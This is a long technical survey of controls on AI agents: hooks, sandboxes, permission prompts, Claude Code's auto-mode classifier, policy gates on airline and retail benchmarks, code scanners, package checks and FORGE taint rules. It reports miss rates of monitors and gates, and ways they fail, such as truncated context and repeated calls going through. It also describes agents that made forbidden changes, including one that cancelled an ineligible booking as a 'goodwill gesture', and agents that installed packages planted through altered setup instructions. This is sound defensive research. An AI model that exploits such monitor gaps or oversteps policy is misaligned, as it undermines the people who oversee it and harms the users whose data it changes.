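Most teams will want at least two of these. The bookshop can use a hook for rules about approval and history, and a sandbox to keep the agent away from files it should never touch. The most dependable control for the database rule may be in the database itself. If the agent's account doesn't have permission to alter tables, the database rejects the change whichever tool sent it. The hook is still useful because its message can explain how to get approval.

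### Programs and models as judges

A deterministic check is faster and more predictable than a model-based one, so it is the better choice whenever a program can get the facts. A model-based check suits the remaining questions. For example, Cursor describes asking a fast model whether a command looks safe and instructing it to allow only operations that read data.

Claude Code can put such a question to a model in a single step, or start a second agent that reads the relevant files before it answers. Anthropic labels the second option experimental. Model-based hooks take longer and use more tokens than scripts, and not every coding agent runs them. Cursor's cloud agents run only script hooks, and Codex skipped model-based hooks as of May.

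### When the facts change before the call runs

A verdict can go out of date between the check and the action. Suppose the agent asks to delete every out-of-stock catalogue entry. The check counts 12 such entries, and the developer approves. Before the command runs, a faulty import sets the stock of 300 other entries to zero, so the command deletes 312 entries. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

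Checking again just before the action catches most of these changes if the program looks up the facts again. A check that only rereads the command will pass it, because the command hasn't changed. Claude Code has a verdict for long waits, `defer`, which works when another program is running Claude Code without a terminal. Claude Code saves the session, which it keeps for 30 days by default, and stops. When the session resumes, the hook runs again on the same call, so the script can look up the stock again. But Claude Code replays most of the notes that earlier hooks added to the conversation without rerunning those hooks, so a note about the current Git commit could be out of date.

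Even a second check leaves a short gap before the action. A lock closes the gap by preventing other changes until the action has finished. Everyone else has to wait, and the lock works only if every program that can change the data respects it. Locks work poorly with `ask`, since the developer might take hours to answer.

It is often simpler to include the condition in the action:

```sql
DELETE FROM titles
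WHERE id IN (/* the 12 approved entries */)
  AND stock = 0;
```

The database now deletes only entries that the developer approved and that are still out of stock. Terraform protects a whole plan in a similar way by comparing snapshot numbers. When the model requests several calls at once and a rule depends on what has already happened, the harness should check and run the calls one at a time. If it checks them all before running any, it can't account for the effects of the other calls.

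### How carefully people answer prompts

An `ask` verdict protects the database only if the developer reads the question. The commonly cited figure that users approve 93 percent of permission prompts comes from Anthropic's article on building auto mode, which gives the rate for Claude Code without saying how many prompts or users it covers. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97 percent.

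A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless, because if 97 of every 100 prompts are for harmless commands, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97. Better evidence comes from an experiment in the August article, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

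The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was comparing people with its own product. But the decline over the session fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which each unnecessary question makes people less careful with the next.

People also avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code presents for approval. Closer attention probably explains only part of the difference, since a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. Still, the difference suggests that developers with limited patience would do better to use it on reviewing the plan.

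### Models in place of prompts

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier, a model that judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. Calls that Anthropic considers low-risk skip the classifier. For other calls, a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and favours blocking. If it flags a call, a second stage reasons about the case before deciding. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards a bad decision.

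On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. At the lower rate, a session of 200 harmless calls would average 0.8 false blocks.

The share of dangerous actions that auto mode missed varies far more between tests:

| Test of auto mode | Cases | Missed (percent) |
|---|---|---|
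| Simulated attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | 5.7 |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 1,053 | 11 |
| Real cases in which Claude Code went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17 |
| Tasks with deliberately ambiguous permission | 128 | 81 |

The last row comes from the first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, as summarised in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test's tasks made the user's aim clear but not how far the agent was allowed to go. Auto mode missed some risky actions because it did not send them to the classifier. The test dates from the spring, and Anthropic has since changed the system.

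The 17 percent figure comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not clearly authorise overwriting the shared history. The independent test consisted entirely of cases like this, which probably explains much of its higher miss rate.

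In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that auto mode let through. Both missed the remaining 110. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because the two groups of users may have been doing different work and a model graded the harm.

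Auto mode therefore looks better than a tired developer clicking through prompts, but not necessarily better than a careful one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The bookshop's rule about database changes is a good use for `ask`, since such changes are rare and only the developer can approve them. The prompt should show the exact statement and the table it would alter. If the agent can read files and run tests without asking, the developer might see only one prompt in a session and read it.

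## What tool-call checks achieve in experiments

The best measurements of tool-call checks come from customer service tasks, mostly from τ²-bench, which also supplied most of Soteria's test tasks. In τ²-bench, a model plays a customer with a request. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a company's database, and the benchmark compares the final database with the one a correct run would leave. The percentages will be different for coding agents, but the reasons a check helped or failed should carry over better.

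### Three outcomes to keep apart

A check can affect:

- how often the agent carries out a forbidden action
- how many tasks it completes
- how many tasks it completes without a violation

An agent that refuses every request commits no violations but completes few tasks. An agent can also break policy and still leave the database in the correct final state, for example by making two changes after the customer has confirmed only one. The benchmark counts that task as completed.

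Yu and colleagues measured all three outcomes for the gates that their NOMOS compiler made from the airline's and the retailer's policies. The agent used gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open-weight model:

| Tasks | Forbidden changes, as a share of all changes (percent) | Tasks completed (percent) | Completed without a violation (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 66.3 | 39.2 | 32.4 |
| Airline, gate | 2.6 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
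| Retail, no gate | 30.8 | 52.4 | 41.0 |
| Retail, gate | 6.9 | 50.2 | 47.8 |

They counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules, which avoids the circularity in Soteria's perfect score. On the airline tasks, the agent made 116 changes with the gate and 353 without it. The violation rate was therefore lower partly because the agent acted less, although it still completed more tasks with the gate.

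On the retail tasks, completion did not change significantly, but more of the completed tasks were free of violations. That gain depends on how the policy's ambiguous confirmation rule is read. If a single "yes" can cover a whole list of changes, the ungated agent already completed 47.1 percent of tasks without violations, and the gate added almost nothing.

Gates can also stop a lot of legitimate work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, NOMOS gates lowered completion of ordinary tasks by as much as 76 points in one group. This was mainly because the legitimate tasks, like the attacks, required the agent to act on a name or account it had found by reading.

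### Forbidden calls that return no error

When the airline's cancellation tool carries out a forbidden cancellation, it reports no error. The agent tells the customer that the booking is cancelled, and the operator sees nothing wrong in the transcript. Reddy and colleagues found that most of their inexpensive agent's failures were silent in this way, so they wrote gates to prevent them.

The four gates are short Python functions that run before any call that changes data. Each one reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason, after which the agent can try something else. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead. One gate checks cancellations against the policy's conditions on fare, timing, insurance and flights already flown. The other three block baggage changes that break the pricing rules or remove bags, changes to the number of passengers,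 and changes to any record the agent has not read in the session.

The benchmark scores a run by replaying its calls on a fresh database that has no gates. Reddy and colleagues removed the rejected calls from the record before scoring, because the replay could otherwise have carried out the cancellations that the gates had stopped.

They ran all 50 airline tasks several times, with and without the gates:

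| Agent model | Runs in each condition | Success without gates (percent) | Success with gates (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6 | 42.0 |
| gpt-4o-mini, replication | 750 | 30.8 | 43.1 |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2 | 71.6 |

For gpt-4o-mini, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain ran from about 4 to 21 points in both experiments. For gpt-5.2, the interval started at 0.4 points and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the run, so they treat that gain as suggestive.

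The gains came mainly from the tasks where a gate stopped something. In the first experiment with gpt-4o-mini, at least one gate fired in 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 percent, a difference that chance could explain. The agent also became more consistent, and the share of tasks it solved on all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 percent.

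In one task, the customer gives a false account of the booking to get a cancellation. The agent with gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while no version without gates did so more than once in 16. The gate checks the booking record, so the customer's story doesn't affect the result. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. A gate can guarantee that a forbidden call does not run, but the agent still has to find an allowed way to finish the task.

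The replication used new random seeds but the same 50 tasks, which Reddy and colleagues had available when they wrote their gates. New tasks would be a better test. The choice of tasks matters a lot, because the gain was 30 points on eight tasks the researchers had picked for this type of failure. A vendor could show a similarly large gain by picking tasks the same way.

### One useful gate and one that was usually wrong

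Reddy and colleagues also checked whether each gate blocked the right calls. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution for the task does not include that call. This check included a fifth gate, for changes to basic economy tickets, which they had tested but left out of the main set.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision (percent) | Change in success when removed (points) |
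|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100 | −2 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78 | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83 | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100 | +4 |

The cancellation gate made half of all the blocks, and its precision, the share of its blocks that were correct, was 100%. Reddy and colleagues credit it with nearly all of the improvement. The baggage gate made 42 blocks, and 40 of them stopped legitimate calls. A team that looked only at the overall success rate would have concluded that its gates worked and kept the baggage gate.

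The last column shows what happened when the researchers removed one gate at a time from the set of five. Success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate, and the drop of 2 points is small compared with the gain of 12. The cancellation gate's perfect precision is therefore better evidence of its value than the removal test. The passenger gate was also right every time, but it did not help the agent complete more tasks. It may still be worth keeping if the rule it enforces matters for its own sake. Precision also doesn't measure how many forbidden calls a gate misses.

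### Showing the rule, warning once, or refusing

Reddy and colleagues did not test whether simply stating the rules more forcefully would have worked as well. The reason attached to each refusal might also have helped the agent. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, come closer to an answer. They had a model turn the same airline policy into 16 rules and tried several ways of giving the rules' verdicts to an agent running Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The agent had the full written policy in every case.

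| How the agent received the verdicts | Tasks completed (percent) | Forbidden changes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 39 | 26 |
| Displayed beside tool results | 52 | 4 |
| One warning, after which an identical call goes through | 49 | 8 |
| Refusal | 54 | 0 |

The three methods do not differ reliably in how many tasks agents complete, so most of that gain may come from giving the agent accurate information at the right moment. They differ more in how often agents make forbidden changes. Agents that received a warning sometimes repeated the call, typically when the simulated customer was pressing them. In one run, the agent acknowledged that the booking did not qualify and cancelled it anyway as a "goodwill gesture". Only refusing the call is reliable enough for a rule that nobody should ever break, such as the bookshop's ban on unapproved database changes.

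### Tools that already enforce the policy

Gates add little when the tools enforce the rules themselves. In τ²-bench's retail domain, the cancellation tool returns an error if an order is no longer pending. When Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight retail tasks, successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37. The drop could be due to chance, but a bug in their gates had blocked corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. On BFCL, a benchmark of function calling, their gate never fired in 200 test cases.

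For the same reason, the bookshop's hook for database changes prevents the most harm when the agent has a powerful account and the database will carry out any valid command.

### Gates that had no significant effect

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested a different kind of gate on the same benchmark and found no significant effect. The study covered 2,160 conversations on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks, with gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini as agents.

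Im's gates use gpt-4.1-mini to judge each proposed change, and they have three settings. The weakest records an objection but lets the change go ahead. The middle setting returns the objection to the agent, allows up to two new attempts, and then lets the last one go ahead. Only the strongest setting can block a change, and it ends the conversation when it does. The most informative comparison is therefore between no gate and the strongest setting.

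The main outcome was a "premature commitment", meaning any change to the database in a task that should leave it unchanged. Without gates, this happened in 19.3 percent of airline conversations and 0.8 percent of retail ones. With the strongest gates, the number of airline conversations with a premature commitment fell from 31 to 24 of 150 for gpt-4.1-mini and stayed at 27 of 150 for gpt-4.1. Neither result was significant.

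On the retail tasks with gpt-4.1, the gates seemed to do some harm. Im checked whether each run changed data when the task required it and left data alone otherwise. Seventeen runs passed this check without gates but failed it with them, while four failed without gates and passed with them. This difference was not significant after correction for the number of statistical tests.

Records of two retail conversations show a fault in the gates. The judging model received only the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters, and only the last 8 if the total was too long. In one conversation, the customer asked for a legitimate change to a pending order. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the gate never received it. The gate rejected the change five times, mostly because nothing confirmed that the order was pending, and then ended the conversation. In the other,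 the shortened record left out the customer's identity check, and the agent gave up after three rejections. Im did not measure how many other failures had the same cause or test repaired gates.

### Why the two studies disagree

The lack of violations could explain Im's retail result, but not the airline one, where almost a fifth of conversations without gates contained a forbidden change. The designs differ in several ways that probably matter more:

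| | Reddy and colleagues | Im, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| What decides | A program | gpt-4.1-mini |
| Evidence | The current database | A shortened record of the conversation |
| After a refusal | The agent continues | The agent gets two more attempts, then the conversation ends |
| Main outcome | The final database is correct | A change happened only if the task called for one |
| Runs of each task | 5, then 15 | 3 per model |

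The two studies' results most likely differ because their checks used different evidence. A long message can't make a program miss a booking date that it looks up. Im's gates also ended the conversation after repeated rejections, so a mistaken verdict could make the whole task fail, while an agent in the other study could still recover. With three runs of each task, Im could also easily have missed a modest benefit, and a fall from 31 to 24 would be useful if it were real.

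A model-based gate can work, but its success depends heavily on which model judges and what it can read. Yu and colleagues compared their program with a model that read the full conversation before each change. With the better of two judging models, the agent completed 47.2 percent of airline tasks, almost the same as with the program, but each run took 74 percent longer. With a model that ran on their own machines, the agent solved only 16 percent of tasks on all five attempts, compared with 32 percent with the program.

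### Judges that miss the violations

Im mainly studied how to score agents, and the results matter to any team that plans to measure its gates with a model. Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations by hand, deciding separately whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and been right to make or withhold a change. They found a forbidden change in 11 of them. A gpt-4.1-mini judge passed all 11, and still passed 10 when it could read the full transcripts. It gave the same verdict twice on 98.2 percent of all conversations but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2 percent, so its consistency did not show that it was accurate.

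A newer judge, gpt-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11. With the policy document in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human reviewers considered entirely correct. A short program that compared whether the task called for a change with whether one happened caught all 11 and failed only 2 of the 55. However, someone has to supply the expected answer for each task, and the program doesn't check whether a change was the right one.

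Im's two human reviewers disagreed about policy compliance in about a quarter of cases, even after discussing the criteria. None of the automatic methods judged compliance better than a rule that labels every conversation compliant. An operator that relies on a model to judge compliance could therefore install a working gate and see no improvement, because the model was already labeling violations as compliant before the gate was added.

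### A gate with a probability threshold

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate that acts on a model's verdict only when the model is very confident. Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the policy. For each tool that changes data, it writes yes-or-no questions (such as whether the user really asked for the cancellation), a rule that combines the answers, and a Python function that calculates facts such as the hours since booking.

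During a conversation, a model called Kev answers the questions by returning a probability for each fixed answer instead of writing text, so it takes little compute to run. An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 0.05 or less. JevAct flags the call if the Python function finds a violation or the answers fail the rule. The agent then gets the reasons and may revise the call twice. After that, its next proposal goes through unchecked, so a forbidden call can still run.

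The low threshold keeps false blocks rare but misses many bad calls. On 260 labelled airline calls, Kev's answers alone flagged 32 of the 101 bad ones and 2 of the 159 good ones. The prepared questions could not catch 42 of the bad calls, because they cover the policy but not the details of the customer's request.

On telecom tasks, where the agent helps customers fix their phones, JevAct also steps in when the agent wants to give up before it has tried the required steps. The main results count tasks that the agent solved in all three of its runs:

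| Agent model | Airline, without / with JevAct (percent) | Telecom, without / with JevAct (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36 / 46 | 11.4 / 17.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68 / 66 | 53.5 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74 / 76 | 57.9 / 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 / 76 | 39.5 / 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 74.6 / 82.5 |

With JevAct, task completion improved for all eight models tested on telecom tasks. On airline tasks, it improved for four of six models and fell for two. These results give little evidence of how many forbidden changes JevAct prevented.

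Further tests cast some doubt on these gains. With GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, success in a single run of each task rose from 50 to 72 percent with the whole gate. The Python functions alone raised it to 68 percent and Kev's questions alone to 57.1 percent, so most of the gain came from ordinary code. As a placebo, the researchers sent every change back to the agent once without checking it. This didn't help GPT-4.1, but it helped another model, gpt-oss-120b, as much as the real gate did. That model seems to have benefited from a second look at its own call rather than from the checks.

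The telecom gains also disappeared when a different model played the customer. The share of tasks solved in all three runs changed by −1.8 points, with a margin of error from −7.9 to +4.4. The gains may therefore not hold with real customers.

### Following the whole procedure

A gate that runs only when the agent tries to change the database can't catch skipped steps that don't change it, such as asking a question or running a diagnosis. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tracks the whole procedure by turning a policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility, asking for confirmation, making the change and verifying it. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model identifies where each open request stands in the graph and gives the agent its next step.

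If the agent tries to make a change too early, PolicyGuide stops the call and explains which step is missing, but only once per customer message. When Kang and colleagues forced the agent to repeat the forbidden call, the second call went through in all 13 test cases, which makes PolicyGuide closer to a warning than to a refusal.

Their airline results separate tasks where the agent should refuse from tasks where it should make a permitted change, which most studies don't do. The agent was GPT 5.4, and the figures are average success rates over four attempts:

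| Method | All 50 tasks (percent) | 24 tasks that call for refusal (percent) | 26 tasks that call for a change (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 64.0 | 86.5 | 43.3 |
| ToolGuard, IBM's compiled guards | 57.5 | 96.9 | 21.2 |
| PolicyGuard, a model that checks each change | 71.0 | 100 | 44.2 |
| PolicyGuide | 77.5 | 97.9 | 58.7 |

ToolGuard made the agent much better at refusing but halved its success on permitted changes. The refusal results alone would make ToolGuard look excellent. These results come from the rival team that built PolicyGuard, but they fit the earlier finding that IBM's guards can't help an agent that fails to take a required action.

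PolicyGuide helped most on telecom tasks. With it, the agent solved 61.4 percent of them on all four attempts, compared with 19.3 percent without a check and 20.2 percent with PolicyGuard. About half of the requirements in the telecom policy depend on doing steps in a particular order, compared with about 5 percent or less in the airline and retail policies. On retail tasks, the gain was less than 2 points and not significant.

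Kang and colleagues also checked whether the agent had followed the procedure on 40 telecom tasks, with four runs of each:

| Method | Runs that completed the task | Runs that also followed the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 79 of 160 | 28 of 160 |
| PolicyGuard | 88 of 160 | 21 of 160 |
| PolicyGuide | 142 of 160 | 90 of 160 |

With PolicyGuard, more runs were completed but fewer followed the procedure. Even with PolicyGuide, 52 of the 142 completed runs skipped a step or did steps out of order. The guidance cost between $0.34 and $0.56 per conversation and made conversations take more than five times as long. That may be acceptable for a coding agent working overnight, but probably not for one that a developer is waiting for.

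### Results with newer models

Gates that run as ordinary programs help most when the agent often attempts something forbidden. Two teams reported how often their gates stepped in on the airline tasks:

| Agent model | Study | Runs in which a gate fired (percent) | Success without / with gates (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | Reddy and colleagues | 33 | 29.6 / 42.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Zhang and colleagues | 24 | 39 / 54 |
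| gpt-5.2 | Reddy and colleagues | 17 | 61.2 / 71.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Zhang and colleagues | 5 | 73.0 / 75.5 |

The last gain is too small to distinguish from zero. Qwen3.6-35B, which is newer and much smaller than Qwen3-235B, rarely attempted anything the policy forbids. Its mistakes were mostly in details that a rule about eligibility can't catch, such as the wrong flight in a change the customer was entitled to make. Qwen3.5-9B, an even smaller recent model, attempted a catchable violation in only 3 percent of runs. Zhang and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their four models whether age, size or training makes the difference.

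The model-based methods show a similar pattern on airline tasks. JevAct sent back fewer than one call per ten runs with Claude Opus 4.6. PolicyGuide raised the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved on all four attempts from 72 to 78 percent, a gain no larger than PolicyGuard's. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 48 to 68 percent, so a capable model can still benefit. Long procedures, such as those in telecom tasks, leave more room for improvement, since GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both did poorly on these tasks without help. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which did best on them without help, gained about 8 points from JevAct, though the study did not test this model on airline tasks.

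As models attempt fewer violations, a gate has less effect on the average success rate, while false blocks and running costs stay about the same. A team can then drop a gate for a minor rule, but a gate may still be worth keeping if one violation could destroy a database. Qwen3.6-35B made 7 forbidden changes in 200 runs without gates and none with gates.

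## Running code scans during a coding session

The gates in the airline experiments check an agent's actions, so they would let through an edit that adds an unsafe query to the bookshop's search. Only a check on the code itself can find the query, and that check can run at several points in a session before the pull request.

The checks vary in speed and depth. A linter flags likely mistakes, such as a misspelled name, and a type checker checks that each function receives the right kind of value. Security scanners search code for dangerous patterns, and secret scanners search for passwords and keys. Tests usually take longest because they run the program.

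| Moment | Suitable checks | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| While the model writes | Package names, a few dangerous patterns | The scan repeats after every line, and the harness has to interrupt the model |
| Before a file write | Passwords and keys, versions in the list of dependencies | A short wait, sometimes for an outside service |
| After an edit | Syntax, undefined names, types | Findings take up space in the prompt, and unfinished code causes false alarms |
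| Before an installation | The package's name, source, version and known vulnerabilities | A lookup for each package |
| Before the agent finishes | Tests, full type check, security scan of all changes | Possibly minutes, repeated after each repair |
| Before a push, which sends commits to the shared repository | Passwords and keys, dependencies, security scan of every edit | Little extra if earlier scans already cover the edits |

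### While the model is writing

The earliest possible scan runs on a half-written program. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Semgrep, a scanner that matches patterns in code. The harness ran Semgrep each time the model finished a line. If Semgrep raised an alert, the harness deleted the flagged line and everything after it. The Steering version then added the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, while the Comment version wrote the warning into the code as a comment. The model then continued writing.

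The researchers compared these methods with two that work on finished programs. FDSP gives the model a scanner's report and has it repair the program over several rounds. Self-Refine has the model criticise and rewrite its own program without a scanner. A program counted as a success only if it worked and was secure. To judge security, they used tests, real attacks or a separate model instead of the scanner that had guided the work.

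These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models they tested:

| Method | RiskyPy, successes (percent) | SecEvalPlus, successes (percent) | BaxBench, successes (percent) | Output tokens on RiskyPy, relative to no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.5 | 31.4 | 38.9 | 1 |
| Comment | 45.7 | 34.3 | 38.9 | 1.9 |
| Steering | 64.4 | 34.8 | 28.6 | 1.7 |
| FDSP | 66.2 | 31.2 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
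| Self-Refine | 63.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 18.3 |

On RiskyPy, the gains for Steering, FDSP and Self-Refine were statistically significant. But the benchmark consists of tasks chosen because their usual solutions trigger scanner alerts, so it favors methods that use a scanner. Self-Refine did almost as well without one. No method significantly helped either of the two older Qwen2.5 models on any benchmark.

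SecEvalPlus shows the opposite problem. Most of the working programs were insecure, but the scanners flagged at most 5.6 percent of the insecure ones, so the model rarely received a warning.

On BaxBench, Semgrep's most common alert contradicted the task. The programs were web servers that had to accept connections from outside their container, and Semgrep flags the setting that allows this as a risk. The prompt told the models to ignore any recommendation that conflicted with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. This broke working programs, whereas a developer who disagrees with a false alarm usually leaves the code alone. Teams should therefore filter out alerts that contradict their requirements before the model receives them.

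Alerts worked best when the fix was simple and local. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one helped two of the three models. Removing `eval`, a function that runs text as code, usually means restructuring the program around it. DeepSeek made the program both functional and secure in 21 of 33 such cases and broke none. The larger Qwen model did so in 2 of 63 and broke 23.

Scanning every line added few tokens but a lot of time. On RiskyPy, DeepSeek took about 2 seconds to write a program without guidance and about 19 with Steering, which was slower than scanning and repairing the finished program. The programs were single files written without an agent's tools, and an agent that can run its code might recover from a bad fix.

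### After an edit

It is easier to run a quick check after the model finishes an edit. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that runs a linter after each edit to a Python file and adds the findings to the tool result. The model can then fix an undefined name before using a turn to run the tests. Every experiment in the study used this feature, so the study does not measure how much it helps.

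In a large project, one edit can produce hundreds of findings. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a harness that gets its findings from a language server, the program that supplies a code editor with error messages. The harness ranks the findings, removes duplicates, and limits how many it shows for each file and in total.

A scanner's finding should probably include the flagged line of code, since a similar addition to a language server's output helped an agent in a small experiment. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026), an agent made edits using a language server that listed every place a function was used. When the list included the surrounding lines of code, the agent's success rate rose from 67 to 83 percent and it used 19 percent fewer tokens, because it no longer had to open each file. Plain text search still did better than either version. *SWE-Master* (2026)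 also reports that two models solved more tasks with language-server tools, but those tools help an agent find code and do not check its edits.

Repeated security scanning and repair takes far more resources than running a linter. *ProdPilot* (2026) cites a study in which reports from two scanners reduced detected vulnerabilities by up to 33 percent. This figure includes only vulnerabilities that a tool detected, and a model can clear an alert without making its program secure. Lunghi and colleagues compared four scanner-guided methods on three models using RiskyPy. The number of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the number of programs that were both working and secure rose significantly in only 2.

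*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies with new experiments, reports a similar result. Repair loops call a model several times, so Kadam compared them with a simple alternative that makes the same number of calls. In the alternative, the model writes several complete programs, and the one that ranks best, partly on scanner results, is kept. The repair loop did better only on the number of issues its own scanner counted, and a model acting as judge rated the loop's code lower.

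### Before a package is installed

A package can run its own code during installation, so a scan afterwards may be too late. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested an attack that changes only a project's written setup instructions. Agents installed whatever package the altered instructions named, although the same models recognised the attack when asked to look for it. A short security prompt and a hook that checked each package's name, source and version before installation closed most of the gap between what the models recognised when asked and what they caught during setup.

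Models also invent package names, and an attacker can register a name that models often invent. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites a study in which 19.7 percent of the packages that models recommended did not exist. PackMonitor checks names while the model is generating text. A team that uses a model through an outside service usually can't control generation that closely, but it can check each name before installing the package.

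*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) is a hook that runs before the agent writes to a project's list of dependencies or runs a command that installs a specific version. It looks up each package in the public registry and blocks the call if the package doesn't exist or the requested version is not the latest. The refusal message includes the version to use.

The evaluation of YUL covered 60 tasks across six package systems. The prompts asked for a feature without mentioning packages, so the agent had to choose them itself. Each task ran three times with and without YUL.

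| Agent and model | Runs with an old version, without YUL | Runs in which YUL led the agent to the latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 42 of 146 (29 percent) | 39 of 42 (93 percent) |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 of 139 (39 percent) | 52 of 54 (96 percent) |

The second column counts only runs in which the agent first tried to use an old version. Agents made this mistake mainly when they typed a version from memory. Without YUL, all 60 runs involving GitHub Actions, a service for automating builds, used an old version. Old versions were rare when the agent used a command that looks up the latest release, such as `go get`.

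These figures measure how current the packages were, not whether they were safe or whether the finished project worked. An old version may have no known vulnerability, and an agent sometimes chooses one for compatibility. Some teams wait a few days before adopting a release in case someone has tampered with it, which YUL would prevent. The bookshop's dependency rule requires an exact version with no known serious vulnerability, so its check should look for that instead of the newest release.

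### Before the agent finishes

The slower checks can run when the agent tries to finish, because the code should be complete enough by then. The bookshop already requires a test run after the last edit. Those tests show whether the search returns the right books, but they will not find an unsafe query unless someone has written a test that tries to exploit it.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined security flaws in agents' work that had passed the study's basic checks. Some agents left out a protection, some added an incomplete one, and others introduced a new flaw while working on something else. Some of these new flaws were in configuration files, build scripts and test code, so a scan should cover everything the agent wrote.

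Such flaws are common. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 105 tasks in C and C++ on which the best combination of agent and model wrote correct and secure code only 23.8 percent of the time. Newer models do better on security, according to Kadam, but leading agents still wrote code that worked but was insecure on about 40 percent of the tasks in another benchmark.

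A security scan at this stage will find some of these flaws. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, with human judgements of 1,080 programs written by models. People considered 61 percent of the programs secure and Semgrep passed 60 percent, but Semgrep's result matched the human judgement for only 65 percent of the programs. CodeQL passed 80 percent and matched the human judgement for 61 percent.

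If a check fails, the agent needs to know what failed and where, but more explanation may not help. In exploratory trials, *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) gave agents one of two kinds of written analysis of their test results, or no analysis. The agents repaired two out of three tasks in each case.

### How FORGE decides

An agent may skip these scans or run them too early. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which can require a scan before an agent pushes its code. It does this by recording which events could have influenced which others.

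FORGE stores each event (a message, tool call or tool result) as a node in a graph, with an arrow to any later event that may depend on it. For example, a tool's result depends on the call that produced it, and the model's next message depends on everything in its prompt.

The rules are in the logic language Datalog. One of FORGE's examples concerns an agent that reads an untrusted document and a confidential file, then tries to send an email to someone outside the company. In simplified form, the rules are:

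```
tainted(E) :- untrusted(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).
secret(E)  :- confidential(E).
secret(E)  :- depends_on(E, F), secret(F).
deny(A)    :- outside_email(A), tainted(A), secret(A).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The first line marks untrusted input as tainted. The second marks anything that depends on a tainted event, so the mark spreads along the arrows through any number of steps. The next two lines do the same for confidential data. The last line blocks an outside email that carries both marks, even if the email itself looks harmless.

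When the agent proposes an action, FORGE:

1. pauses the action and waits until the graph includes everything the action depends on
2. collects facts about the action, the user's verified identity and the earlier events
3. works out everything that follows from those facts under the rules
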